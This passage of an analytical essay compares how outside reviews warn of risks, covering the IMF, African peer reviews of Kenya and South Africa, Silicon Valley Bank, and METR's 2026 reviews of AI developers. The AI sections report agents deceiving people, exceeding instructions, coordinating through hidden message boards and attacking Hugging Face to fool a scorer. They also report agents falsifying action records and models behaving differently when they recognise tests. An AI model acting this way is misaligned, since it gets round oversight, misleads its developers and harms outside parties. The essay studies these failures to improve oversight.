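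Officials who disagree with the staff can also write a statement for the IMF to publish alongside the report. This gives governments an alternative to refusing consent, although IMF directors complain that few people notice the statements. The IMF keeps them separate from the staff's own views. It also allows corrections of errors and ambiguity. In 2023, 76% of country reports had such corrections, but staff are not allowed to use them to change their assessment.

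Asking for consent before the reviewed party knows the verdict seems to work best. A government that wants an IMF loan is expected to agree to publication before the report on its request goes to the Board, and it normally won't have read the report, because staff may not share drafts. If it refuses, management will generally not recommend the loan. If it agrees and later changes its mind, it puts its next loan payment at risk. The IMF published all 81 of the 2023 reports that dealt only with loans. In the example of the 100 reviewed institutions, binding consent of this kind would have led to the publication of the 12 bad reports that the institutions withheld. The arrangement works for the IMF because these governments need the money, and a reviewer with nothing to offer would find it harder to get the same promise.

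## What happens after a warning

A published warning can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. In some disasters that look like failures of detection, reviewers had reported the weakness more than a year beforehand. The people they warned disputed the finding, had no duty to respond, or began a remedy that took too long. Sometimes the crucial finding was one of dozens, and nothing marked it as more important than the others.

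### Peer reviews of Kenya and South Africa

The African Peer Review Mechanism is a voluntary scheme in which African Union members let outsiders examine how they govern. It began in 2003 and had 35 members by 2015. A country first assesses itself. A visiting team then gathers evidence, and a panel of "eminent persons" writes a report. Adebayo Adedeji, who led South Africa's review, told the Mail & Guardian that if a government disagreed, the panel stood by its report and attached the government's reservations. Other heads of state then discuss the report with the country's leader, and the government commits itself to a programme of action.

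The reports on Kenya and South Africa are the strongest evidence that reviewers can detect serious risks, even though they come only by invitation and might be expected to flatter their hosts.

An 18-member team from the African Peer Review Mechanism, led by panel member Graça Machel of Mozambique, visited Kenya in October 2005, during a bitter campaign over a new constitution. Voters rejected the draft in November, and the president dismissed nearly his whole cabinet. The panel was worried enough to send three people back in April 2006. The Mechanism's *Country Review Report of the Republic of Kenya*, dated May 2006, called Kenya "a bastion of stability" compared with its neighbours, but added that it had many of the "markers of civil strife elsewhere", including strong ethnic divisions, political manipulation and deepening poverty.

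The panel also described organised attacks in 1992 and 1997, both election years. The 1992 attacks killed about 2,000 people and displaced 500,000. An official inquiry had named politicians and officials who helped cause the violence, but many never faced investigation or prosecution, and some still held office. The panel urged the government to redistribute land and asked the African Union to send senior mediators to help settle the constitutional dispute.

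On 30 December 2007, 19 months after the date on the report, Kenya's electoral commission announced that President Mwai Kibaki had won a second term. His opponents disputed the result. By late February, largely ethnic violence had killed more than 1,000 people and driven 300,000 from their homes, according to the International Crisis Group's *Kenya in Crisis* (2008).

In South Africa, the panel wrote that an atmosphere of xenophobia "seems to be emerging", particularly against black people from elsewhere in Africa, and that competition for work was making it worse. It said the problem "should be nipped in the bud". These passages appear in *Getting Back to Good Governance this Africa Day*, by SAIIA, a South African think tank that follows the scheme. The panel also wrote that foreigners were "being subjected to brutality and detention".

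South Africa's government had more than a year to consider the warning about xenophobia. In January 2007, the Mail & Guardian's *Peer review sees corruption as SA pitfall* reported that Reuters had obtained a copy of the report, which listed xenophobia among the country's potential pitfalls. African leaders discussed the report in July, and the government released it in December. In May 2008, mobs attacked migrants in several cities. At least 67 people died and tens of thousands fled, according to the news site IOL.

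### How the South African government replied

The government published its reply in the same book as the report. It agreed that "more needs to be done to fight xenophobia" and said it was committed to educating people against prejudice. SAIIA's *Can we not see ourselves in the immigrants we despise?* records that the government nevertheless "strongly disputed" that illegal immigrants suffered brutal treatment. President Thabo Mbeki went further at the leaders' meeting in July, calling the panel's finding that xenophobic tendencies prevailed "simply not true", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Mbeki critical of crime issues in APRM report* (2007).

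A government can accept most of a review and still leave out the finding that matters most. Officially, South Africa had not rejected the APRM report. Mbeki's office said in the South African Government's *Presidency on African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) Country Review Report* (2007) that he welcomed it, that his concerns were about the panel's methods, and that the programme of action included most of the report's key recommendations. The office's summary of that programme covered racism, crime, land reform and much else, but not xenophobia. IRIN's *South African Government gets lowest rating on xenophobia by APRM* reported that the programme itself did not mention xenophobia either.

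### How specific the warnings were

The panel identified the main sources of conflict in Kenya and the provinces where violence had broken out before. However, the summary of its findings on democracy did not mention the election due in December 2007. It also praised the electoral commission for its independence in the referendum. The same commission later announced the disputed election result. The reviewers understood why Kenya was vulnerable, but they did not identify what might set off the violence that followed the election.

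Their warning was also not hard to produce. Kenya held multiparty elections in three years between 1992 and 2002 and saw organised attacks in two of them, so anyone who knew this history had reason to worry about the next election. In *Peace, Security and the African Peer Review Mechanism*, Gruzd (2007) asked whether the scheme's reports, including Kenya's, were incisive enough to promote peace. He published this three months before the violence, so hindsight can't have influenced him.

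The South African warning was more specific about the likely victims and one of the causes, but its best-known passages give no place, date or likely scale. The finding of "brutality and detention" also seems to describe officials' behaviour more than mob violence. It fits the attacks in May less well than it fits a police raid on a Johannesburg church on 30 January 2008, when officers arrested about 500 refugees, some with valid permits.

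Both reports count as detection if detection means identifying the underlying weakness, which is the standard the IMF's evaluators applied to its staff. They are only two of the 17 country reviews the scheme had carried out by 2015, so they don't establish a detection rate.

### Why the warnings changed so little

The panel's recommendations are not enforceable, and SAIIA reports that governments set many of them aside. In Kenya, neither the government nor civil society took the lead in carrying out the programme of action. IOL reports that Kenya's planning minister, Wycliffe Oparanya, later said the country could have avoided the conflict if it had taken the report seriously.

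He was speaking after the event, and the government could hardly have settled decades of land disputes in 19 months. But mediators could have arrived within weeks. The African Union sent mediators, led by Kofi Annan and including Machel, only in January 2008, after the killing had begun.

Some possible responses in South Africa were cheap. Civil society groups called for a national summit on xenophobia after the 2007 warning. Laura Kganyago, a civil society representative quoted by IOL, said the government had long refused to support one because it would cost R2 million (then less than $300,000).

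Nobody can say that a summit would have prevented the attacks, but the refusal is hard to defend on grounds of cost, especially after dozens of people had died. According to Adebajo in *Prof Adebajo on ‘Thabo Mbeki’s Xenophobia Denialism’*, Mbeki years later criticised Kenya's government for ignoring its warning but still denied that South Africa had a problem with xenophobia.

### Silicon Valley Bank

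An American bank can't openly ignore the Federal Reserve the way a government can ignore an African peer review. Even so, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed on 10 March 2023, triple the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023).

The Fed published a review of its own supervision that April. The review relied heavily on letters and ratings with dates on them, and it was fairly harsh about the Fed's staff, even though an institution that judges itself may be tempted to go easy on its leaders or blame old policies. The Fed's inspector general also found that supervision had not evolved with the bank's growth (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

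The bank mostly served technology companies and their investors. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to withdraw quickly if they became worried. The bank had invested much of the deposit money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

#### One finding among 31

Since 2019 supervisors had issued 54 findings, which they call "matters requiring attention" or, if urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". A critic testifying to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had not prioritised their findings or focused them properly on the financial risks that caused the bank to fail.

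The open findings in the Federal Reserve review support the complaint about priorities. Of the 31 findings, 13 concerned computer systems and data, and ten concerned weaknesses closely connected with the failure. Six of those ten were about liquidity (the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back), three were about its board, risk management and internal audit, and one was about how it modelled interest rates. Supervisors had marked 12 of the 31 as urgent. A manager working through those 12 in date order would have dealt with software vulnerabilities, IT equipment and suppliers before reaching liquidity.

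#### Sixteen months of escalation

| Date | What supervisors did | Time before failure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank 2 (satisfactory) overall and 1 (strong) for liquidity | 22 months |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity; considered a downgrade but postponed it | 16 months |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings on the board, risk management and audit | 9 months |
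| August 2022 | Cut the overall rating to 3 (less than satisfactory) and liquidity to 2; planned an enforcement agreement | 7 months |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest-rate modelling | 4 months |
| January 2023 | Planned to downgrade the rating for interest-rate risk | 2 months |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting the enforcement agreement when the bank failed | None |

The satisfactory overall rating that critics cite had ended seven months before the collapse, but all six liquidity findings from November 2021 were still open. The planned downgrade for interest-rate risk also came too late, although it concerned deficiencies dating back to 2020, according to JD Supra.

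Supervisors postponed the first downgrade partly because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The bank had just moved to the Fed's programme for firms with over $100 billion in assets, and the new team wanted more evidence before overturning that rating. Staff also told the Fed's reviewers that they felt pressure from policymakers to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement about its technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

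Supervisory resources were also tight. Between 2016 and 2022 American banking assets grew by 37%, while the number of Fed supervisors fell by 3%. The Fed's Board reviews its regional supervisors every year, but these reviews didn't reveal the problem. In 2022 Board staff wrote that the team responsible for Silicon Valley Bank had shown "superior ability".

#### What supervisors did not see

Supervisors noticed that Silicon Valley Bank managed its risks badly but did not realise how dangerous its finances had become. In November 2021 they told the bank that its stress tests and emergency funding plan were inadequate. But in August 2022 they judged that it had "a sufficient buffer" of liquidity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

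By then the bank had improved its stress test, as supervisors had asked. At the end of that month the test showed the bank would be about $18 billion short after 30 days of heavy withdrawals. In October managers changed two assumptions in the test, which lowered the bank's estimated cash need by about $13 billion without adding any cash. Supervisors knew about the change but left it for their next annual liquidity review, which they had not finished when the bank failed.

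Managers treated interest-rate risk in a similar way. The bank had breached its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk for years. In April 2022 managers assumed, with little evidence, that depositors would keep their money in the bank longer, which made the risk look smaller. They also removed hedges that would have protected earnings if rates kept rising.

In December 2022 the supervisory team wrote to senior Fed staff that liquidity would be the bank's greatest exposure in a recession. By then, clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. But supervisors had few concerns about the bank's actual liquidity in January and February, and told it only about weaknesses in how it managed liquidity risk.

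Faster escalation might not have saved the bank. The Fed's reviewers concede that better emergency funding might still not have been enough after such a sudden run. But in November 2021 interest rates had not yet begun to rise, so selling or hedging its long-term bonds would have cost the bank much less than a year later.

### Inspections can reduce harm without predicting it

In these cases, warnings failed to prevent harm. Successful warnings are harder to see because the disasters that reviews prevent never appear in the record. One way to measure their effect is to inspect randomly chosen workplaces and compare injuries there with injuries elsewhere.

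As with bank examinations, a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces could make inspections appear to cause harm, because inspectors usually visit workplaces that already seem dangerous. Comparing the same firm before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a firm inspected after an unusually bad year would probably have had fewer injuries the next year anyway. Even statistical adjustments for such differences can give highly inaccurate results, according to AISP (2014).

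California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The study measured how injuries changed over time in each group, so a constant difference between the groups would not distort the result.

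Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers detected no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival. They could have missed small effects on jobs, but the results don't support the common complaint that inspections drive firms out of business.

Together, the two figures imply that the average injury cost about 19% less. Inspections may therefore have prevented serious injuries in particular, although a few very expensive cases can strongly affect such totals. The lower average is also evidence against inspected firms merely hiding more injuries, because minor injuries are easier to hide and hiding them would have raised the average.

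The inspectors did not have to predict who would get hurt to prevent an injury. Making a firm put a guard on a saw, for example, may have prevented one years later. But the inspectors could also fine employers and order them to correct hazards by a set date, powers that many reviewers lack. The study measures the combined effect of inspections and these powers, so it doesn't show that a visit followed only by advice would work as well.

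### Which follow-up rules have evidence behind them

The best evidence supports giving reviewers, or the regulators they report to, the power to impose substantial penalties. The California inspectors had this power. In Gujarat, nearly all the fall in pollution came from the plants most at risk of closure. Less evidence supports publicity, and very little supports deadlines alone.

#### Deadlines

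The main argument for deadlines is that slow remedies can come too late. Suppose the time weaknesses take to cause harm averages two years and follows an exponential distribution, as in the delay-time model. A remedy that takes 16 months, as long as Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings had stayed open, would then come too late for 49% of the weaknesses that reviewers find, compared with 12% for a remedy that takes three months.

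A deadline helps only if it applies to the remedy itself. Silicon Valley Bank had 90 days to respond to the urgent findings of May 2022, but the response was mainly an assessment of the gaps in its risk management and audit, so the bank could meet the deadline without becoming any safer. Some remedies take years, however, and a very short deadline may encourage managers to rewrite a policy instead of fixing the underlying problem.

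#### Public tracking

South Africa promised to report its progress to the African Peer Review Mechanism (APRM) every six months and to other African leaders every year. Its first progress report mostly listed achievements since the end of apartheid in 1994, many of which had nothing to do with the review. SAIIA's *Implementing the APRM* (2011), a later assessment by civil society groups, gave the government the lowest possible rating on xenophobia and noted "an element of denialism" among some officials. This independent tracking gave the public a more honest account than the government's own report, but it did not end the xenophobic attacks, which broke out again in 2015.

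Publicity may work better when the public can punish an institution directly, as uninsured depositors did when they withdrew money from American banks with published enforcement orders. Ordinary supervisory findings like those Silicon Valley Bank received remain secret and carry no fines, according to Banking Dive. Publishing all of them could start runs on sound banks. Publishing only the total number of overdue urgent findings across all banks might be safer, and would put pressure on supervisors without naming any bank.

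#### Escalation

In August 2022, Fed supervisors gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent company a deficient rating for governance. Under an existing Fed escalation rule, that rating created a presumption that they would take enforcement action, but the rule set no time limit. Several offices had to agree on the text of the enforcement agreement, and they delayed it further while they considered whether to include results from upcoming examinations. As a result, the bank went seven months without an agreement.

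The Fed's reviewers say that in May 2022 supervisors could have required temporary controls while the bank fixed its deeper problems. These could have included limits on the risks it took, extra reports to its board or an independent outside review. Limits on risk would have reduced the potential harm immediately and given managers a reason to finish fixing the problems.

The case also suggests that supervisors could impose such controls automatically when an urgent finding stays open past its deadline, and lift them only after checking that the danger itself has fallen. Otherwise managers could escape the controls by changing a model's assumptions, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed theirs when their stress test showed a shortfall. Nobody appears to have tested automatic controls in a trial like the one in California, but regulators could do so by introducing them at randomly chosen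 institutions first.

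## What outside reviews of AI developers have found so far

Outsiders review frontier AI developers by invitation. Unlike the Federal Reserve with Silicon Valley Bank, they can't fine a company or limit the risks it takes. They also have a very short record. In May 2026 METR, the Berkeley nonprofit, published two warnings that people can now check against later evidence. One concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the other AI agents acting without permission inside four companies. Two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate, but they give some idea of what these reviews catch and miss.

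### From single models to whole companies

METR began by testing models one at a time. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer and the other three, on DeepSeek and Qwen models, without the companies' involvement. These evaluations measured how much a model could do on its own, and some were done just before the model's release.

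A release date is a poor time to look for some of the most serious risks, because developers use their strongest models internally first. A model can help write code, run experiments and train its successor for months before the public hears of it. METR's *Updates* records that in January 2025 METR argued that pre-release testing was not an adequate way to manage AI risk. Some models are never released, so a reviewer who examined models only at launch would miss them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which was more capable than anything it sold and which it did not plan to release.

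An intermediate step was to review a company's own account of its risks. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. An earlier draft of the review had raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of these before publishing. Anthropic now issues risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

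In 2026 METR carried out two wider assessments: the joint review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, and an eleven-week study inside Anthropic in the autumn. METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026 called periodic reviews of companies "much more promising" for assessing misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers don't want) than reviews of one model at its release.

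### Whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

If AI systems speed up AI development, every other risk from AI arrives sooner and people have less time to prepare. Developers therefore watch for signs that AI is automating their own research.

#### The warning in May

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It based this conclusion partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. In its May review, METR objected that the sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

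A more important objection was that Anthropic had mainly considered whether AI could fully automate research. AI could make research much faster long before that. METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would change before full automation was close.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields. That conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's next big model, Claude Mythos Preview, was a much larger advance than usual.

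#### Estimates over the summer

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how much more productive Anthropic's researchers had become, starting from an eightfold rise in the company's code output. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results.

If extra code is a poor substitute for researchers' other work, they will spend less of their time coding as AI makes it faster. Code output could then rise eightfold only if AI made coding at least 23 times faster, and researchers would be about 2.75 times as productive overall. If extra code is a good substitute, they will spend almost twice as long coding, so the same rise would require only about 4.2 times as much code per hour. By Kwa's calculation, which also appears on METR's site, researchers had plausibly become more than twice as productive. Some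 of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering events up to 15 July. It said AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its confidence fell partly because its models now scored so highly on its best tests that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

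A private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. "Less than two" was accurate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

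The size of Model 2's lead also depended on the measure. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, about a month's progress. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Anyone watching only the general index would have missed most of the change relevant to automated research.

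#### The assessment in November

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The reviewers held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The reviewers neither requested nor received hands-on access to the unreleased models.

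The published part of the analysis relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| How METR estimated the change | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
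| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how to treat task difficulty, and METR thought most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

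METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused Anthropic's faster progress. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. On that estimate, if Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

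Staff thought AI had made them far more productive than the overall pace of progress would suggest. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, models would not improve 12 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and the experiments might fail.

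The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer or an expert can easily grade the result. AI may have improved less at open-ended work, such as deciding which research idea to pursue. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions. METR saw no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Readers have to take more on trust than usual because Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence.

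Most, but not all, of the METR team supported the overall estimate. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His agreement is only modest support, because Anthropic was about to go public and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

The reviewers' prior expectations are more reassuring. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Before 2008, the IMF's staff tended to read their evidence as confirming what they already believed, whereas METR's team changed its mind. That makes wishful thinking or a taste for alarming results a less likely explanation of METR's conclusion.

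#### How early the warning was

METR's May review identified a real gap in Anthropic's February argument. Fourteen weeks later, Anthropic's own August report described the kind of partial acceleration that the argument did not account for. METR's measurement followed in November, six months after its warning. The warning was useful, and more specific than a general statement that AI might speed up research.

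When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in May, it pointed out that Anthropic had not properly considered an acceleration in progress. METR did not measure the acceleration itself until the autumn, when it used extensive internal data and estimated that progress had been faster since October 2025. By that estimate, the acceleration was about seven months old when METR raised it.

The reviews were also slow compared with the pace of the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, and thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In the 16 weeks between those dates, Anthropic finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4. At twice its old pace, it would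 have made about 32 weeks' worth of its earlier progress in that time.

Nobody has observed a catastrophe from automated research, so this case has no lead time in the usual sense. It instead tests whether reviewers can detect a change that might lead to harm. They detected one late, but before any known disaster.

### Agents acting without permission

In a joint review of four companies, METR's staff studied what AI agents could do, whether the agents would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies would catch them. The reviewers used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies and records of real misbehaviour.

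METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment of unauthorised agents, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

The review also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. In this review and later work, external testers found that developers' systems for monitoring their agents caught much bad behaviour but varied in quality and had exploitable weaknesses.

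#### The attack on Hugging Face

METR published its findings on 19 May. Less than eight weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit known software flaws, and it had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

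The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer, which made no such check. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for some hours beforehand joined the attack. The investigators' search found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none did, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

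#### How specific the warning was

METR's most accurate finding was about the agents' motive. Agents that routinely break rules to appear to have completed hard tasks are likely to do the same with impossible ones, and this happened at OpenAI, one of the four companies METR had reviewed. The attack came within the "coming months" that METR's warning covered.

METR's June summary was much less specific about where and how the problem might occur. It did not identify a particular company, test or piece of software as the weak point. It also did not mention that agents from separate runs might find each other and cooperate, or that an outside company might be the victim. A manager at OpenAI could have responded by checking whether agents were breaking rules during hard tests, but would not have known which test to check first.

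The attack also differed somewhat from the event METR had warned about. METR's forecast concerned agents that set themselves up without permission and resisted removal. OpenAI had started these agents itself and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing. Counting the attack as a full success for the forecast would require broadening its definition after the event.

METR correctly identified an underlying weakness but not what would turn it into an incident, so the warning resembles the peer review of Kenya more than the safety factor at Brumadinho. Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack, called it "absolutely wild" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and listed what had surprised her. METR's researchers would presumably have been less surprised if the warning had been specific.

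Later evidence suggests that the weakness was common. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic searched its own records and found 141,006 test runs in which its models had unintended access to the internet. In three incidents, they had hacked real websites. Anthropic had not noticed until then, although it had automatically reviewed many of its models' transcripts and had cited those reviews as a reason to expect that it would notice serious misbehaviour.

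After the investigation, Cotra forecast that frontier agents would probably be able to establish a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, by around the end of February 2027. This forecast will be easier to score because it includes a specific capability and a date, though people would still have to agree on a test.

#### What the reviewers could not have seen

METR gathered its evidence in February and March. OpenAI has said its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents breaking out of test environments as early as that month. If these were the first signs, even a perfect review in March would not have found the message boards.

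The warning window was then about two months. If similar weaknesses have two-month windows on average, then under the delay-time model perfect reviews would catch 17% of them if held yearly, 32% if held every six months and 79% if held monthly. One incident can't establish the average, but it suggests that METR's tentative plan to repeat the exercise in late 2026 would leave too long a gap.

Testing individual models before release would not have closed this gap. METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 26 June. OpenAI says that on that same day an agent first gained administrator access to the system later used for the message board. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running Sol. Nearly all the others were running an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

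Scale was another obstacle. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would start a message board if it had the chance. A reviewer who tested 500 agents would have only about a 5% chance of seeing this, whereas a company running tens of thousands would probably see it several times. Once a board exists, agents that would never have started one may still join.

The evidence was hard to read, even for investigators who knew what they were looking for. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts and ended with about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The additional data substantially changed their understanding of the incident. They could not test the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

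The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the text because nobody could read so much in the time available. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed errors in its work and a tendency to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

They also could not say whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how training had produced the behaviour, because the agreed scope excluded both questions. It also excluded the period from 13 to 19 July, when agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems. That episode is closer to the rogue deployment METR had warned about, and outsiders know much less about it than about the attack.

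### When a model recognises a test

Hospital staff take more care when surveyors are in the building. AI models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and their developers may not be able to tell when a model has recognised one.

Many current models reason in writing when they work on hard problems, and reviewers can read that reasoning. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that this might not apply to simple thoughts, such as noticing that a situation looks like a test. A model might act on such a thought without writing it down, so transcripts that never mention a test are weak evidence that the model believed it was being used for real. METR raised related concerns in its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, according to a summary by PulseAugur.

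In August 2026 Anthropic argued that its assessments are only partly undermined when models recognise that they are being tested. Mowshowitz objected that this undermines the assessments much more if the model is dangerous. Suppose 95 of 100 models are harmless and behave the same way whether or not they recognise a test, while the other five behave well only when they recognise one. Recognition would then change the behaviour of only 5% of the models, but it could hide every dangerous one.

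The attack on Hugging Face provides some of the clearest evidence from 2026 that models adjust their behaviour to suit a test. The agents had read about ExploitGym and formed a theory of how the scorer worked. Some then warned newcomers not to look at the answers, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen them. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' transcripts were clearly interested in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it.

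In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They did not try to disguise their written reasoning, so the investigators could learn their motives from it. Recognising the test also seems to have made these agents behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave better. Either way, reviewers who assume that a model behaves the same in tests and in ordinary use will be wrong, and they may not know whether its ordinary behaviour is better or worse.

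If a model recognises a test, repeating the test does little to help, because the model will probably recognise it again and reviewers will keep missing the same problems. Records of what models do in ordinary work partly help, and METR relied on them in its joint review while giving little weight to benchmarks designed to measure misbehaviour. But these records are useful only if someone at the company has noticed an incident and is willing to share it.

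### What outsiders could learn from public information

Developers would have had less reason to let reviewers in if public documents had given the same warnings, and in some respects those documents came close. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked for signs of faster progress in public data. It found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

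But revenue is an ambiguous sign. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so their combined revenue would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth sped up. Higher revenue also doesn't show that research is going faster, although it pays for more computing power.

The companies' own safety documents contained stronger hints. On the forum LessWrong, a user called wunan quoted a reader of one developer's published account of a model. The reader had noticed that, according to the account, the model had nearly exhausted all the tests of AI research ability. The median heavy user reported being twice as productive with it. The reader concluded that the developer had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Sceptics in the discussion thought the productivity figures were inflated, and without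 internal data neither side could settle the matter.

Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including the newest internal models made a one-off jump a less convincing explanation. It also raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document.

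Public scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, have the same limitation to the extent that they grade companies on published information. They help readers compare companies by recording whether each has a safety policy and how much it discloses. But nobody could have marked Anthropic down for using Model 2 before August 2026, when the company revealed that the model existed. OpenAI's agents had been building message boards in training since May, but the public learned of this only when the company described it at a security conference in August, after the attack.

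## Designing reviews of AI developers when disclosure needs consent

Reviewers working inside Anthropic or OpenAI could have learned of Model 2 or the message boards before the public did, but their contracts would have determined whether they could tell anyone. American developers decide whether to admit reviewers, so each company negotiates what a reviewer may see and publish. Those terms changed quickly in the autumn of 2026.

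### The terms agreed in autumn 2026

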